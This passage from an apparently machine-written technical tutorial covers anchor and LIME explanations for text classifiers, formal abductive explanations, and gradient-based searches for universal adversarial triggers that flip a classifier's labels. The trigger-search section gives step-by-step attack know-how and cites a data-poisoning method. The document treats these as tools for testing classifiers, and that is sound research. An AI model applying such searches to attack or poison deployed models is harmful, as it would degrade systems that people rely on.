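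Two recent methods use newer, more fluent language models to make copies for LIME-style explanations. According to *LIME-LLM*, the LLiMe method of Angiulli and colleagues (2025) uses a large language model to paraphrase the text. LIME-LLM chooses at random which words to replace, as LIME does, but uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, once for each choice. The model writes either neutral text meant to preserve the label or text meant to be a counterfactual near the classifier's decision boundary. The paper reports more faithful and more stable explanations.

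Neither method computes anchors, and both would need changes to do so. A paraphrase may drop the anchor's words, which every copy must contain. Instructions about the label are a more serious problem. If the language model is told to preserve the label, the anchor's precision partly measures how well the model followed that instruction, and if it is told to produce text near the decision boundary, the precision will be too low. A suitable prompt would ask for natural text containing the anchor's words and would not mention the label. The number of copies is another obstacle, since one anchor can require hundreds or thousands.

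### How coin-flip replacement orders the words

UNK replacement is crude, but it is simple enough to analyse mathematically. The proofs by Lopardo and colleagues, which assume an exhaustive search, cover classifiers with two labels whose only input is a TF-IDF score for each word. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the text by a factor v that is larger for rarer words:

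v = ln( (N + 1) / (N_w + 1) ) + 1

Here N is the number of documents in a corpus and N_w is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 1,000 reviews, v is about 2.2 for a word that occurs in 300 of them and about 7.2 for a word in only one. "UNK" is not in the corpus, so its score is zero.

A linear classifier multiplies each TF-IDF score by a coefficient λ, adds up the results and a constant λ₀, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Under UNK replacement, each occurrence of a word outside the rule survives a coin flip with probability 1/2. Suppose a word occurs m times in the text and the rule A fixes a of those occurrences. The total for a random copy then has the following mean μ and variance σ², where the sums run over the different words in the text:

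μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ λv(m + a)

σ² = ¼ Σ λ²v²(m − a)

The total is a sum of many independent terms, so in long texts it approximately follows a normal distribution. This gives

prec(A) ≈ Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a precision of 0.95, the mean has to be about 1.64 standard deviations above zero.

Fixing one more occurrence of a word removes that occurrence's share of the variance and raises the mean by λv/2, where λ is the word's coefficient and v is its inverse document frequency. The search therefore adds words to the anchor from highest to lowest λv, leaving out any with a negative coefficient. Suppose "good" has a coefficient of 1.5 and occurs in 300 of 1,000 reviews, while "luminous" has a coefficient of 0.6 and occurs in one. Then λv is 3.3 for "good" and 4.3 for "luminous", so the search adds "luminous" first despite its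 smaller coefficient.

The proof requires that λ₀ is not too negative and that the rule contains at most half of the text. The bound on the approximation error is 7.15/√d multiplied by factors of at least 1, where d is the number of different words in the text. It can fall below 0.05 only if the text has more than 20,000 different words. The practical support for the approximation comes from simulations, in which it fitted well even when d was small.

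For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues have a conjecture instead of a proof. They replace λ with the gradient of the output with respect to the word's TF-IDF score, because small changes to a text affect a network's output almost linearly. To test the predicted ranking, they ran the released code ten times on each text that a classifier labelled positive. They compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the ranking, using the measure of overlap described earlier. The table gives the average overlap for all these texts and, after the slash, for those the classifier gave a probability below 0.75.

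| Classifier | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.59 |
| 3-layer network | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.68 |
| 10-layer network | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.81 |
| 20-layer network | 0.73 / – | 0.60 / – | 0.63 / 0.74 |

The dashes mark cases with no reported figure. In every other case the overlap is higher for the less confident predictions, for which fewer short rules pass the threshold. The exhaustive search chooses the most precise of the shortest rules, but the released code has no such step. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) describes the code's choice among the passing rules as random. A low overlap therefore means that an anchor is a poor guide to which words have the most weight, not that the anchor is false.

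### A required word that vanishes

With coin-flip replacement, each occurrence of a word is kept or replaced independently. This is why the anchor could omit "very" in Lopardo and colleagues' example of a classifier that requires both "very" and "good". If the review contains "very" at least five times, "good" alone meets a threshold of 0.95.

The number five comes from the settings, not from the classifier. If the scheme replaces each word with probability r and "very" occurs m times, the chance that every "very" disappears is rᵐ, so {"good"} reaches a threshold τ when

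rᵐ ≤ 1 − τ

With r = 1/2, "very" drops out of the anchor once it occurs four times at a threshold of 0.90, five times at 0.95 and seven times at 0.99. Alibi users can also change r. At r = 0.2, two occurrences are enough at the usual threshold of 0.95, because the chance that both are replaced is only 0.04. At r = 0.8, 14 occurrences are needed at the same threshold.

LIME avoids this problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together. If an anchor search used a single coin flip to decide whether to replace all occurrences of a word together, {"good"} would have a precision of 0.5 however often "very" occurred, and "very" would stay in the anchor. This design is also better for testing whether the label depended on "very" rather than on one particular occurrence of it.

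The effect has little chance to occur in short texts. Lopardo and colleagues found that words rarely occurred more than three times in the short restaurant reviews, while the highest count in the longer Yelp reviews was 75. If an anchor for a long text omits a word that the text repeats often, the omission therefore needs checking.

### Differences between runs

An anchor can also change between runs when the classifier, text and scheme stay the same, because the program draws new copies each time. In the FRED paper, Lopardo and colleagues measured this instability by averaging the overlap between the first anchor and the anchors from repeat runs. An average of 1 means that every run returned the same words.

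For RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, the average overlap was 0.85 on restaurant reviews and 0.64 on the longer IMDB reviews. LIME scored 0.93 and 0.81 on the same tasks. For a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, anchors scored 0.75 on Yelp reviews. The RoBERTa figures are rough estimates because they come from only two repeat runs per text, compared with ten for the random forest.

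Averages can hide large differences between texts. In Lopardo and colleagues' tests of a ten-layer network on restaurant reviews, half of the reviews showed no variation across ten runs. It is therefore hard to judge from a single anchor how stable it is.

A stable anchor can still be uninformative. For DistilBERT on IMDB, the anchors in the FRED paper were identical in every run, but removing an anchor's words lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.003 on average. Removing the words in LIME's explanations, which covered 29% of each text compared with 4% for anchors, lowered it by only 0.019. The classifier was evidently so confident that few words made any difference on their own.

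### Checks before reporting an anchor

Checking whether an anchor depends on how the copies were made requires at least two replacement schemes. UNK replacement and a language model are a useful pair because they fail in different ways. It is hard to choose between schemes by scoring the quality of their explanations, since the scoring usually involves replacing words too. In the FRED paper, for example, the version of FRED that masked words scored slightly better than the one that used opposite-sentiment words. But the masking version also selected more words, and the scoring used "UNK" to remove words, which may have favoured that version.

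Each scheme should be run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine which copies the program draws. Alibi uses seed 0 by default, so repeating a run without changing the seed only draws the same copies again. Ten seeds, as many as the runs Lopardo and colleagues did per text, are enough to count how often each word appears in the anchor. This count is more useful than a single anchor when several rules pass, which can also happen when words are redundant.

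Computing the anchor at several thresholds, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, can reveal a word that is missing at the lower ones. In the example with five occurrences of "very", the anchor is {"good"} at 0.95 but includes "very" at 0.99. With seven occurrences, the anchor would omit "very" even at 0.99. Any word that occurs often is worth testing directly, by replacing all of its occurrences at once and checking the label.

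The copies need to be read, especially those on which the label changed. With each anchor, Alibi returns examples where the label stayed the same and examples where it changed. They show whether the precision comes from plausible texts or from implausible ones, such as questions about toenails in flowcharts. They also show whether a changed label was a mistake or a reasonable response to a review whose meaning had changed.

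A report should then list every anchor, including those that disagree, with its scheme, replacement probability, threshold, seed and measured precision. For the sentence in the Seldon tutorial, it would state that "flashy" alone was sufficient in only one of the five settings, UNK replacement. It would also state that "flashy" and "exercise", a word few readers would have suspected, each appeared in four of the five anchors.

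## Reading an anchor, and what it leaves out

An anchor supports a claim only about inputs that resemble the copies on which the program measured it, though readers can easily take the claim more broadly. In the dog-photograph example from the 2018 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, the original question is "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor "What" keeps the answer "dog" even when the question is about the floor. But the system doesn't answer "dog" to every "What" question about the photograph. It answers "white" to "What color is the wall?", another example in the same paper.

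That answer is consistent with the anchor. Under the part-of-speech scheme, every copy has seven words and the same structure as the original, so "What color is the wall?", which has five, can't be among them. The anchor therefore supports only the claim that, for this photograph and for questions built like the original, the system answers "dog" at least 95% of the time as long as "What" remains.

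The anchor doesn't apply to other photographs, because the program varied only the question. It also gives no information about questions without "What". The system answers "on the floor" to "Where is the dog?", but the anchor would be just as valid if the system answered "dog" to that question too.

### A sufficient word that the model does not need

Suppose a review contains eight different words of praise, one of which is "superb", and a toy classifier labels it positive if at least two of them remain. The replacement scheme swaps each word for a placeholder with probability 1/2. With no word held fixed, the label changes only if the scheme leaves none of the eight words or exactly one, so the empty rule has precision

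1 − (1 + 8)/2⁸ = 247/256 ≈ 0.965

If the rule fixes "superb", the label changes only if the other seven words all disappear, and the precision rises to

1 − 1/2⁷ = 127/128 ≈ 0.992

"Superb" is therefore an anchor at the usual threshold of 0.95. But deleting it from the review leaves seven words of praise, and the label stays positive. Under this replacement scheme, the word is sufficient for the label but not necessary. The same is true of each of the other seven words, so it would be misleading to say that the classifier labeled the review positive because of "superb".

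The table gives the precision of several rules under this scheme and under a harsher one that replaces each word with probability 0.8.

| Words held fixed | Replacement probability 0.5 | Replacement probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 0.497 |
| One neutral word | 0.965 | 0.497 |
| One word of praise | 0.992 | 0.790 |
| Two words of praise | 1 | 1 |

The empty rule's precision is the baseline for judging any anchor. Here, fixing "superb" raises precision by less than three percentage points. In the earlier toy example, where the classifier checked only for "great", fixing that word raised precision from 0.5 to 1. A report that gave only the final precision would make the two words look almost equally important.

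In such a case, the choice of software affects what a user sees. The search that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018 starts with one-word rules and never tests the empty rule, so it always returns at least one word. A beam of ten can hold all eight words of praise and two neutral ones, such as "film". All ten rules have a true precision above 0.95 and the same coverage, and the search replaces its current best anchor only when it finds one with higher coverage. It could therefore return "film", which the classifier ignores, instead of a word of praise.

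Alibi tests the empty rule first, so it can return an empty anchor for this review. But a precision of 0.965 is close enough to the 0.95 threshold for chance to decide the outcome. If Alibi tests the empty rule on 100 copies, more than five of them will change label about one time in seven. The observed precision is then below 0.95, and Alibi adds a word. Two runs on the same review could therefore produce an empty anchor and a one-word anchor.

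Measuring the baseline separately, by running the classifier on about 1,000 copies with no words held fixed, is safer and gives the empty rule's precision to within about one percentage point. The next step is to look for competing anchors. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, note that the shortest anchor is not always unique, although the program returns only one. Measuring every one-word rule for a 30-word review on 100 copies each takes 3,000 queries. If eight words qualify as anchors, the label did not depend on any one of them alone, including the one the program returned.

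Replacing words more often can also expose the problem. With a replacement probability of 0.8, the empty rule and every one-word rule fail, so the search has to hold two words of praise fixed, which matches the classifier's actual rule. Raising the threshold to 0.995 at the original replacement probability has the same effect.

### Long anchors and clashing anchors

The anchor would be much longer if the toy classifier required all eight words of praise. Fixing seven of them would give a precision of only 0.5, so the search would have to include the eighth. Each word would also be necessary, because deleting any one would change the label. The length of an anchor therefore depends on how much evidence the input contains beyond what the label requires, as well as on the strength of particular words.

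Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one married blue-collar worker with a high-school education, a model gave a probability of 0.57 for the higher income. The anchor for this prediction contains nine of the record's 12 attributes, including his age group, race and country. It applies to very few other people, and a reader learns little from it except that the model was close to changing its answer.

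The researchers acknowledge this limitation and add that predictions of very rare classes can have the same problem. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful for such a record because its weights could give some insight into the model, although users might still apply those weights to the wrong cases. For a claim about a single word, a long anchor is a clear negative result because the search found no single word that was enough to keep the label under the replacement scheme.

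Two anchors can also conflict. In the 2018 paper, "not" with "bad" is an anchor for a positive label, and "not" with "good" is an anchor for a negative one. The review "The acting is not good, but the plot is not bad" contains both, so at least one rule must give it the wrong label. Both rules can still have high precision on the copies that the program used, because those copies came from short sentences about one opinion and few would have contained the other anchor's words.

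The researchers reply that high precision makes clashes unlikely. This argument is most convincing when new inputs resemble the copies, and weaker for long reviews, which can contain the words of many anchors. If both rules held for every input, they could never clash, because a single review can't receive two labels.

### Explanations that hold for every input

Some researchers compute rules with that stronger guarantee, using logical proof instead of sampling. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, describes the main kind, the abductive explanation. Take an input whose features have the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and let F be the set of all possible inputs. A feature can be a column in a table or a word in a text. A set S of features is an abductive explanation for the label c if

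for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

and if removing any feature from S would make this statement false. In the language of anchors, the rule has a precision of exactly 1 over the whole of F and contains no spare conditions.

Proving such a statement requires white-box access and a model that a program can translate into logical formulas. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Their procedure starts with every feature fixed at its value in the input. It then lets one feature vary and uses a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to check whether any input that matches the remaining fixed features gets a different label. If such an input exists, the procedure fixes the feature again.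 Otherwise, it leaves the feature free and moves on to the next. The procedure needs only one pass through the features.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, each tree checks one feature, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. For a bear, which the model labels a mammal, the explanation is the single feature "milk". An animal that produces milk gets a mammal score of 0.3615, and no other class can score more than 0.2853. "Milk" therefore guarantees the mammal label for any combination of other features that the dataset's format allows, including feathers and fins.

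The same model labels a pit viper a reptile, and the anchor for this prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. None of the model's seven trees checks hair or teeth, so half of the anchor's conditions don't affect its predictions. The abductive explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

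Even an explanation with this guarantee may not be the only one. The published tree scores imply that replacing "a tail" with "venomous" in the pit viper's explanation gives another rule that holds for every input. Marques-Silva calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every possible explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For the pit viper, having no feathers is necessary, having a tail is relevant but not necessary, and hair is irrelevant.

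This definition of necessity closely matches the test of replacing one word and checking the label. A result that Marques-Silva describes implies that a feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when some change to that feature alone would change the label. One successful substitute is enough to prove a word necessary, but an experimenter may want to know how often a random substitute succeeds.

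The review with eight words of praise shows what a full list of explanations would add to an anchor. Any two of the eight words guarantee a positive label, so the review has 28 abductive explanations. Each word belongs to seven of them, so every word is relevant but none is necessary. "Superb" alone is not an abductive explanation, because the label turns negative if the other seven words all disappear. The anchor search still accepts it, because all seven disappear in only one copy out of 128.

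For some simple models, it is practical to list every abductive explanation of a prediction, meaning every minimal set of features that guarantees it. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) compares anchors with the features that occur most often in these explanations. The two usually overlapped well, but in more than 2,000 cases an anchor contained none of the most common features. Such an anchor may still pass its precision test.

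### How often anchors fail the stricter test

Ignatiev and colleagues also used their solver to check anchors on five tabular datasets. For each dataset, they trained a boosted-tree model with 50 trees per class and computed an anchor for every distinct record. The solver then looked for a counterexample, a combination of values that matched the anchor but received a different label. The last column gives the average length of the shortest explanations that hold for every input.

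| Dataset | Records | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in anchor | Average conditions in shortest guaranteed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (rearrest) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

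Lending is the exception because its predictions have very short guaranteed explanations, and most anchors match them. On the other four datasets, anchors are at least one condition shorter on average than a guarantee requires. Marques-Silva cites these results to argue that nobody should use explanations of this type where trust matters, especially where a failure could be catastrophic.

An anchor is only meant to hold with high probability. With a threshold of 0.95, one copy in 20 can change its label, but Ignatiev and colleagues' test counts an anchor as incorrect if a single counterexample exists anywhere. Marques-Silva quotes the 2018 paper's informal description, according to which changes to the other features "do not matter". In the next sentence, however, Ribeiro and colleagues write that the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and their formal definition includes the threshold.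 The counterexamples therefore show that people shouldn't treat an anchor as a guarantee, but not that the reported precision is wrong.

To test the reported precision, researchers have to measure how common the counterexamples are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal outputs are all either −1 or 1. They translated each network into a logical formula and estimated the number of inputs that satisfied it. An anchor's precision over the whole input space is then

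(inputs that match the anchor and keep the label) / (inputs that match the anchor)

In tests on the Adult, Lending and Recidivism datasets, anchors ranged from fairly accurate to rather inaccurate, depending on the dataset.

This result is harder to dismiss than a single counterexample because it measures the same kind of quantity that the anchor program reports. But the two figures come from different distributions. The count gives every combination of values equal weight, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues filled in the free columns of a table from real records. An anchor could hold on 99% of realistic records but on a much smaller share of all possible combinations. Narodytska and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests on inputs close to the original record.

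Many of the combinations a solver considers could never occur. In the Adult data, for example, it may consider a husband who has never married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and told the solver to ignore inputs that broke them. On average, more than 99% of unseen records satisfied these rules. For boosted trees, the average length of the shortest guaranteed explanation fell from 5.02 to 2.84 features on Adult and from 6.04 to 4.04 on Recidivism.

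Yu and colleagues report that the estimated correctness of anchors can also improve significantly when the solver excludes impossible inputs. Marques-Silva accepts that the results are then less negative on average, but still doubts that explanations of this type can make AI more trustworthy. The dispute is partly about which inputs should count, a problem that also arises when choosing a replacement scheme.

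*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a compromise called a probabilistic abductive explanation. Like an anchor, it has to keep the label on a chosen share of inputs, but for decision trees a program can calculate this share from the model instead of estimating it from samples. In experiments on large decision trees, these explanations were short and met their stated precision. Anchors were longer and less precise, whether the researchers weighted inputs according to the data or equally. Anchors also often included features that were not on the tree's path to the prediction, as in the pit viper example.

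These datasets are all tables, so the results may not carry over directly to text. The word "superb" would be an abductive explanation on its own only if the classifier kept its label whatever words surrounded it. A good sentiment classifier should fail that test, since the surrounding words could make the review scathing. Solvers also still struggle with large neural networks, according to Marques-Silva. An anchor with a carefully chosen replacement scheme is therefore a more practical test for a modern text classifier, as long as readers treat its precision as an estimate for that scheme.

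A guaranteed explanation also covers only the inputs that contain its features. One might hope to explain everything a model does with a short set of rules, but Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this is impossible for a good model of a sufficiently complex task. They measure the complexity of the task by the average length of the shortest program that could produce the right output from each input. Apart from small terms, their result is

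model's average error + length of complete explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The error here is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text. If the task is complex and the error is low, a complete explanation must be long. The proof doesn't rule out short, accurate explanations of a single prediction, such as "milk" for the bear. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

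### Rules compared with weights

An anchor can leave out words that a LIME explanation would include. For the earlier toy classifier, which accepts either "good" or "not" with "bad", the anchor is "good" alone. Lopardo and Garreau got the same anchor for a classifier that checks only for "good", so the anchor did not distinguish the two classifiers. LIME gave a high weight only to "good" for the simpler classifier, but positive weights to all three words for the other one.

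Weights can also show evidence against a label. In another test, Lopardo and Garreau used a linear classifier with a coefficient of 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and zero for every other word. LIME gave "love" a negative weight, but the anchor was again "good" alone. An anchor can't show that a word made the prediction less likely, because it contains only words that help keep the label.

Lopardo and Garreau then measured how well each method identified the words that contributed most to a linear classifier's score. Anchors again overlapped little with those words on the longer Yelp and IMDB reviews, and LIME did better in less time. On IMDB, LIME averaged 0.7 seconds per explanation, compared with 34 seconds for anchors.

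This test favours LIME, which is designed to estimate weights, while an anchor search looks only for a small sufficient set. Tests of prediction favour anchors more. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on unseen tabular records, the average precision of anchors never fell below 93%. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every record was right between 66% and 81% of the time. In another simulation, the user applied LIME only when its linear model gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned until the precision matched that of anchors.

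At equal precision, neither method consistently covered more records. For boosted trees, LIME covered 20.2% of the Adult records and anchors 9.7%, but on Lending LIME covered 9.1% and anchors 28.4%. LIME had the higher coverage in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model. A real user couldn't reproduce this result, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the test data. The best values ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models on the same dataset. An anchor has the advantage that the user can see from the rule itself whether it applies.

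Ignatiev and colleagues also ran the counterexample test on LIME, treating the features in each explanation as a rule. LIME's rules had fewer counterexamples than anchors on four of the five datasets (61.3% against 80.5% on Adult, for example). But LIME's user must choose how many features it returns, and the researchers used the length of a guaranteed explanation, which was usually longer than the anchor. A longer rule leaves fewer features free to vary, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method chooses better features.

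### Whether anchors help people predict a model

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw ten of a model's predictions and then tried to predict its output on ten new records. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after a second. Each student worked on both the Adult and the Recidivism data, with anchors for one and LIME for the other. They then predicted a system's answers to 20 questions about each of two photographs, before and after seeing explanations.

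The students could choose "I don't know", and were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident. Precision is the share of their predictions that were correct, and coverage is the share of questions for which they made a prediction. Each cell gives the figure for LIME, then the one for anchors.

| Task and explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
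| Adult, one | 68.3% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 43.1% | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Adult, two | 89.9% / 87.4% | 78.5% / 62.3% | 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Recidivism, one | 98.1% / 97.8% | 55.4% / 24.6% | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Recidivism, two | 72.9% / 95.8% | 63.1% / 45.4% | 24.4 / 19.2 |
| First photograph | 57.5% / 93.0% | 71.5% / 31.9% | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 76.3% / 98.9% | 54.2% / 27.3% | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Before they saw any explanation, the students' precision was 54.8% on Adult, 83.1% on Recidivism, and 61.5% and 68.4% on the two photographs. With anchors, precision was above 90% in every case except Adult with two explanations. With LIME, precision varied much more, and on the first photograph it was lower than with no explanation. Students also worked faster with anchors on every task. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

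The ranking of the two methods changes if the score is the share of all outputs that students predicted correctly, with LIME ahead in all six rows of the table. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough estimate of this share. After one explanation on Adult, students with LIME predicted about 61% of the outputs correctly, compared with 43% for students with anchors. On Recidivism, students with one anchor answered "I don't know" so often that they correctly predicted only about 24% of the outputs, compared with 53% with no explanation.

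On the first photograph, students predicted wrongly on about 30% of the questions with LIME and about 2% with anchors. Anchors mainly helped the students recognise when they didn't know the answer. A study that makes people predict every output would remove most of this benefit, so it could find little or no advantage for anchors without contradicting the 2018 results. Anchors suit users for whom a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction.

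The study was also small. If the students were split evenly, each figure for Adult and Recidivism comes from about 13 people and 130 questions, and a coverage of 24.6% means they made only about 32 predictions. All the students knew some machine learning, and the researchers were testing their own method.

It is also unclear how much of the students' success came from the anchors. After seeing one anchor, they made predictions for 43.1% of the Adult records, but in the simulations an average anchor covered at most 10.7%. The students may have seen unusually broad anchors, or they may have combined the rule with what they had learned from the ten earlier predictions. The drop in precision to 87.4% after a second anchor suggests that some students also applied the rules too widely.

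None of the tasks involved classifying text, so the photograph questions are the closest test of how people use rules about words. An anchor such as "What" is easy to apply because a user only has to look for the word and predict the same answer. But a student could correctly predict "dog" for the question about the floor without knowing whether the system ignored the word "floor" or processed it and gave more weight to the dog in the picture.

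## Searching for a trigger that works on any input

An anchor applies only to texts that contain its words. The test for an overriding word shows whether one of those words, such as "superb", would also change the labels of other texts, but someone has to choose the word first.

A trigger search looks through the whole vocabulary for the word or short sequence that moves texts most strongly towards a chosen label, without needing a word to test in advance. It also helps someone who started with "superb" judge that word's effect, because changing the labels of 40% of reviews means little if dozens of unrelated words do the same.

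### What the search minimises

Wallace and colleagues define the best trigger by an average over a dataset. Let T be a set of texts, y the target label, and p(y | w + t) the classifier's probability for y on the text t with the trigger w added. The search looks for the w that minimises

average over all t in T of −ln p(y | w + t)

The term −ln p is the loss for one text. It is 0 if the classifier gives y a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. To find a trigger that makes the classifier label positive reviews as negative, the experimenter fills T with positive reviews and sets y to "negative".

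Experimenters usually want to know the share of texts whose label changes, but that share moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. The loss is used as a substitute because it responds to every small change in probability. However, the two measures can rank triggers differently. Suppose one trigger raises the probability of "negative" to 0.45 on every review. Its average loss is 0.80, and it changes no labels. Another raises the probability to 0.9 on half of the reviews and leaves it at 0.1 on the rest. Its average loss is higher, at 1.20, but it changes half of the labels. A report on a trigger should therefore give the share of changed labels as well as the loss.

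### The search, step by step

The most direct search tries every word in the vocabulary. With 20,000 words and 100 reviews, testing every one-word trigger takes two million predictions, which is practical for a small classifier and needs only black-box access. The same search is infeasible for three-word triggers, because there are eight trillion of them.

Wallace and colleagues use a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, a method for changing single characters in one text at a time. A classifier represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers. Let e be the vector of the word now in the trigger, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the average loss with respect to e. Swapping the words then changes the loss by approximately

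(e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The estimate is linear, meaning that it assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from e to e′. Running the network once forwards and once backwards gives g, which then serves for every word in the vocabulary.

The full search goes as follows:

1. Set every word of the trigger to "the", and add the trigger to a batch of texts.
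2. Compute the gradient for each trigger word, averaged over the batch.
3. Score every word in the vocabulary with the linear estimate, and shortlist the k words with the lowest scores.
4. Run the classifier on the batch with each shortlisted word in the trigger, and keep the word with the lowest real loss. For a longer trigger, do this one position at a time, from left to right.
5. Take another batch and return to step 2, until the trigger stops changing.

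With k = 20, one round for a one-word trigger takes 21 forward runs of the batch and one backward run, instead of 20,000 forward runs.

### One step with three words

Suppose a toy vocabulary contains only "the", "canyon" and "lantern", and the batch holds two positive reviews. The target label is "negative". If the trigger word has the vector (a, b), the losses are

review 1: 0.2 + (a − 2)²

review 2: 0.2 + (b − 1)²

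The search starts from "the", whose vector is (1, 0). The loss on each review is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.30 for "negative". The gradient is (−2, 0) for the first review and (0, −2) for the second, so the average is (−1, −1). Raising either number in the vector should therefore lower the average loss. "Canyon" differs from "the" by (1, 1), which gives an estimated change in the average loss of 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −2.

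| Word | Vector | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| canyon | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
| lantern | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | −5 | +1.5 |

"Lantern" has the lowest estimated loss, 1.2 − 5 = −3.8, although a loss can't be negative. The real loss rises to 2.7 because "lantern" lies in roughly the right direction from "the" but so far away that it overshoots the low point. "Canyon" lowers the real loss to 0.2 and raises the probability of "negative" to 0.82 on both reviews.

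If the search used only the estimate, it would choose "lantern" and end up with a worse trigger than it started with. With a shortlist of two, step 4 measures both words and keeps "canyon". The average gradient at "canyon" is (0, 0), so in the next round the estimated gain from any swap is zero.

Real searches have the same problem. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes errors in gradient-based token searches to candidates far from the current token, where a linear estimate is least accurate. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), which uses a similar search to construct harmful training examples, computes the real loss for the 50 best-scoring tokens because the estimate "may be loose". Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates for sentiment and 40 for SNLI, and found that testing more candidates greatly improved a five-word sentiment trigger. *ADAPT* (2026) still includes this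 combination of a gradient shortlist and a real check among the methods for finding text that strongly activates a chosen part of a language model.

Other refinements mattered less. Beam search helped little or not at all on classifiers, and starting from a different word gave similar results. Wallace and colleagues also ran the search from several random starting points, and each run ended with a similar loss, so a model can have many triggers that work about equally well. A published trigger is one of these, and its particular words may depend a lot on chance.

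### The experimenter's choices

Longer triggers usually have more effect, but not always. When Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, ran the search of Wallace and colleagues on a sentiment classifier, the five-word trigger left 10.7% of positive reviews correctly labelled and the eight-word trigger left 15.5%. Longer triggers are less useful for testing a claim about one word. If a three-word trigger changes a label, each word might contribute, or one might cause the change alone. The experimenter can find out by adding each word on its own.

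The objective allows a trigger at either end of a text, and Wallace and colleagues put their classifier triggers at the front. A trigger tuned for one position may fail in the other. When they moved four question-answering triggers from the front of the passage to the end, one became more successful and three became less so. A claim that a word overrides the rest of the text should state the position tested or be based on tests of several positions.

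The texts used to measure a trigger should be different from those used to find it, because the search picks whatever works best on its own batches. Wallace and colleagues searched on the development sets and measured accuracy on the test sets. The precaution seems to matter little for short triggers, since a few words can be fitted only loosely to individual texts. Song and colleagues report results on both kinds of text for their own triggers, and the two never differ by more than 2.5 percentage points.

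Excluding words has a much bigger effect on what the search returns. If no words are excluded, a search for a negative trigger on film reviews will return insults. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the search on SST without excluding any and got "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Adding "bad bad bad" instead cut it to 37.8%. Neither result exposes a fault in the model, since a person might also hesitate over a favourable review that opens with those words.

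Wallace and colleagues used a published list to ban sentiment words, but such lists have gaps. Song and colleagues also barred listed sentiment words, and their search still returned "vividly riveting soar" as a positive trigger. The experimenter therefore has to read the trigger and decide whether its words legitimately carry the label. An experimenter testing "superb" keeps that word in the test and uses the ban to find the strongest trigger outside the list, which shows how far a word with no obvious bearing on the label can move the classifier.

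A low accuracy also needs a control. Song and colleagues drew 256 random strings of words and kept the one that lowered accuracy the most. The table compares its effect with that of the three-word trigger found by gradient search.

| Dataset and true label | No trigger | Best of 256 random strings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0% | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| SST, negative | 82.6% | 32.8% | 9.1% |
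| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 17.4% | 0.1% |
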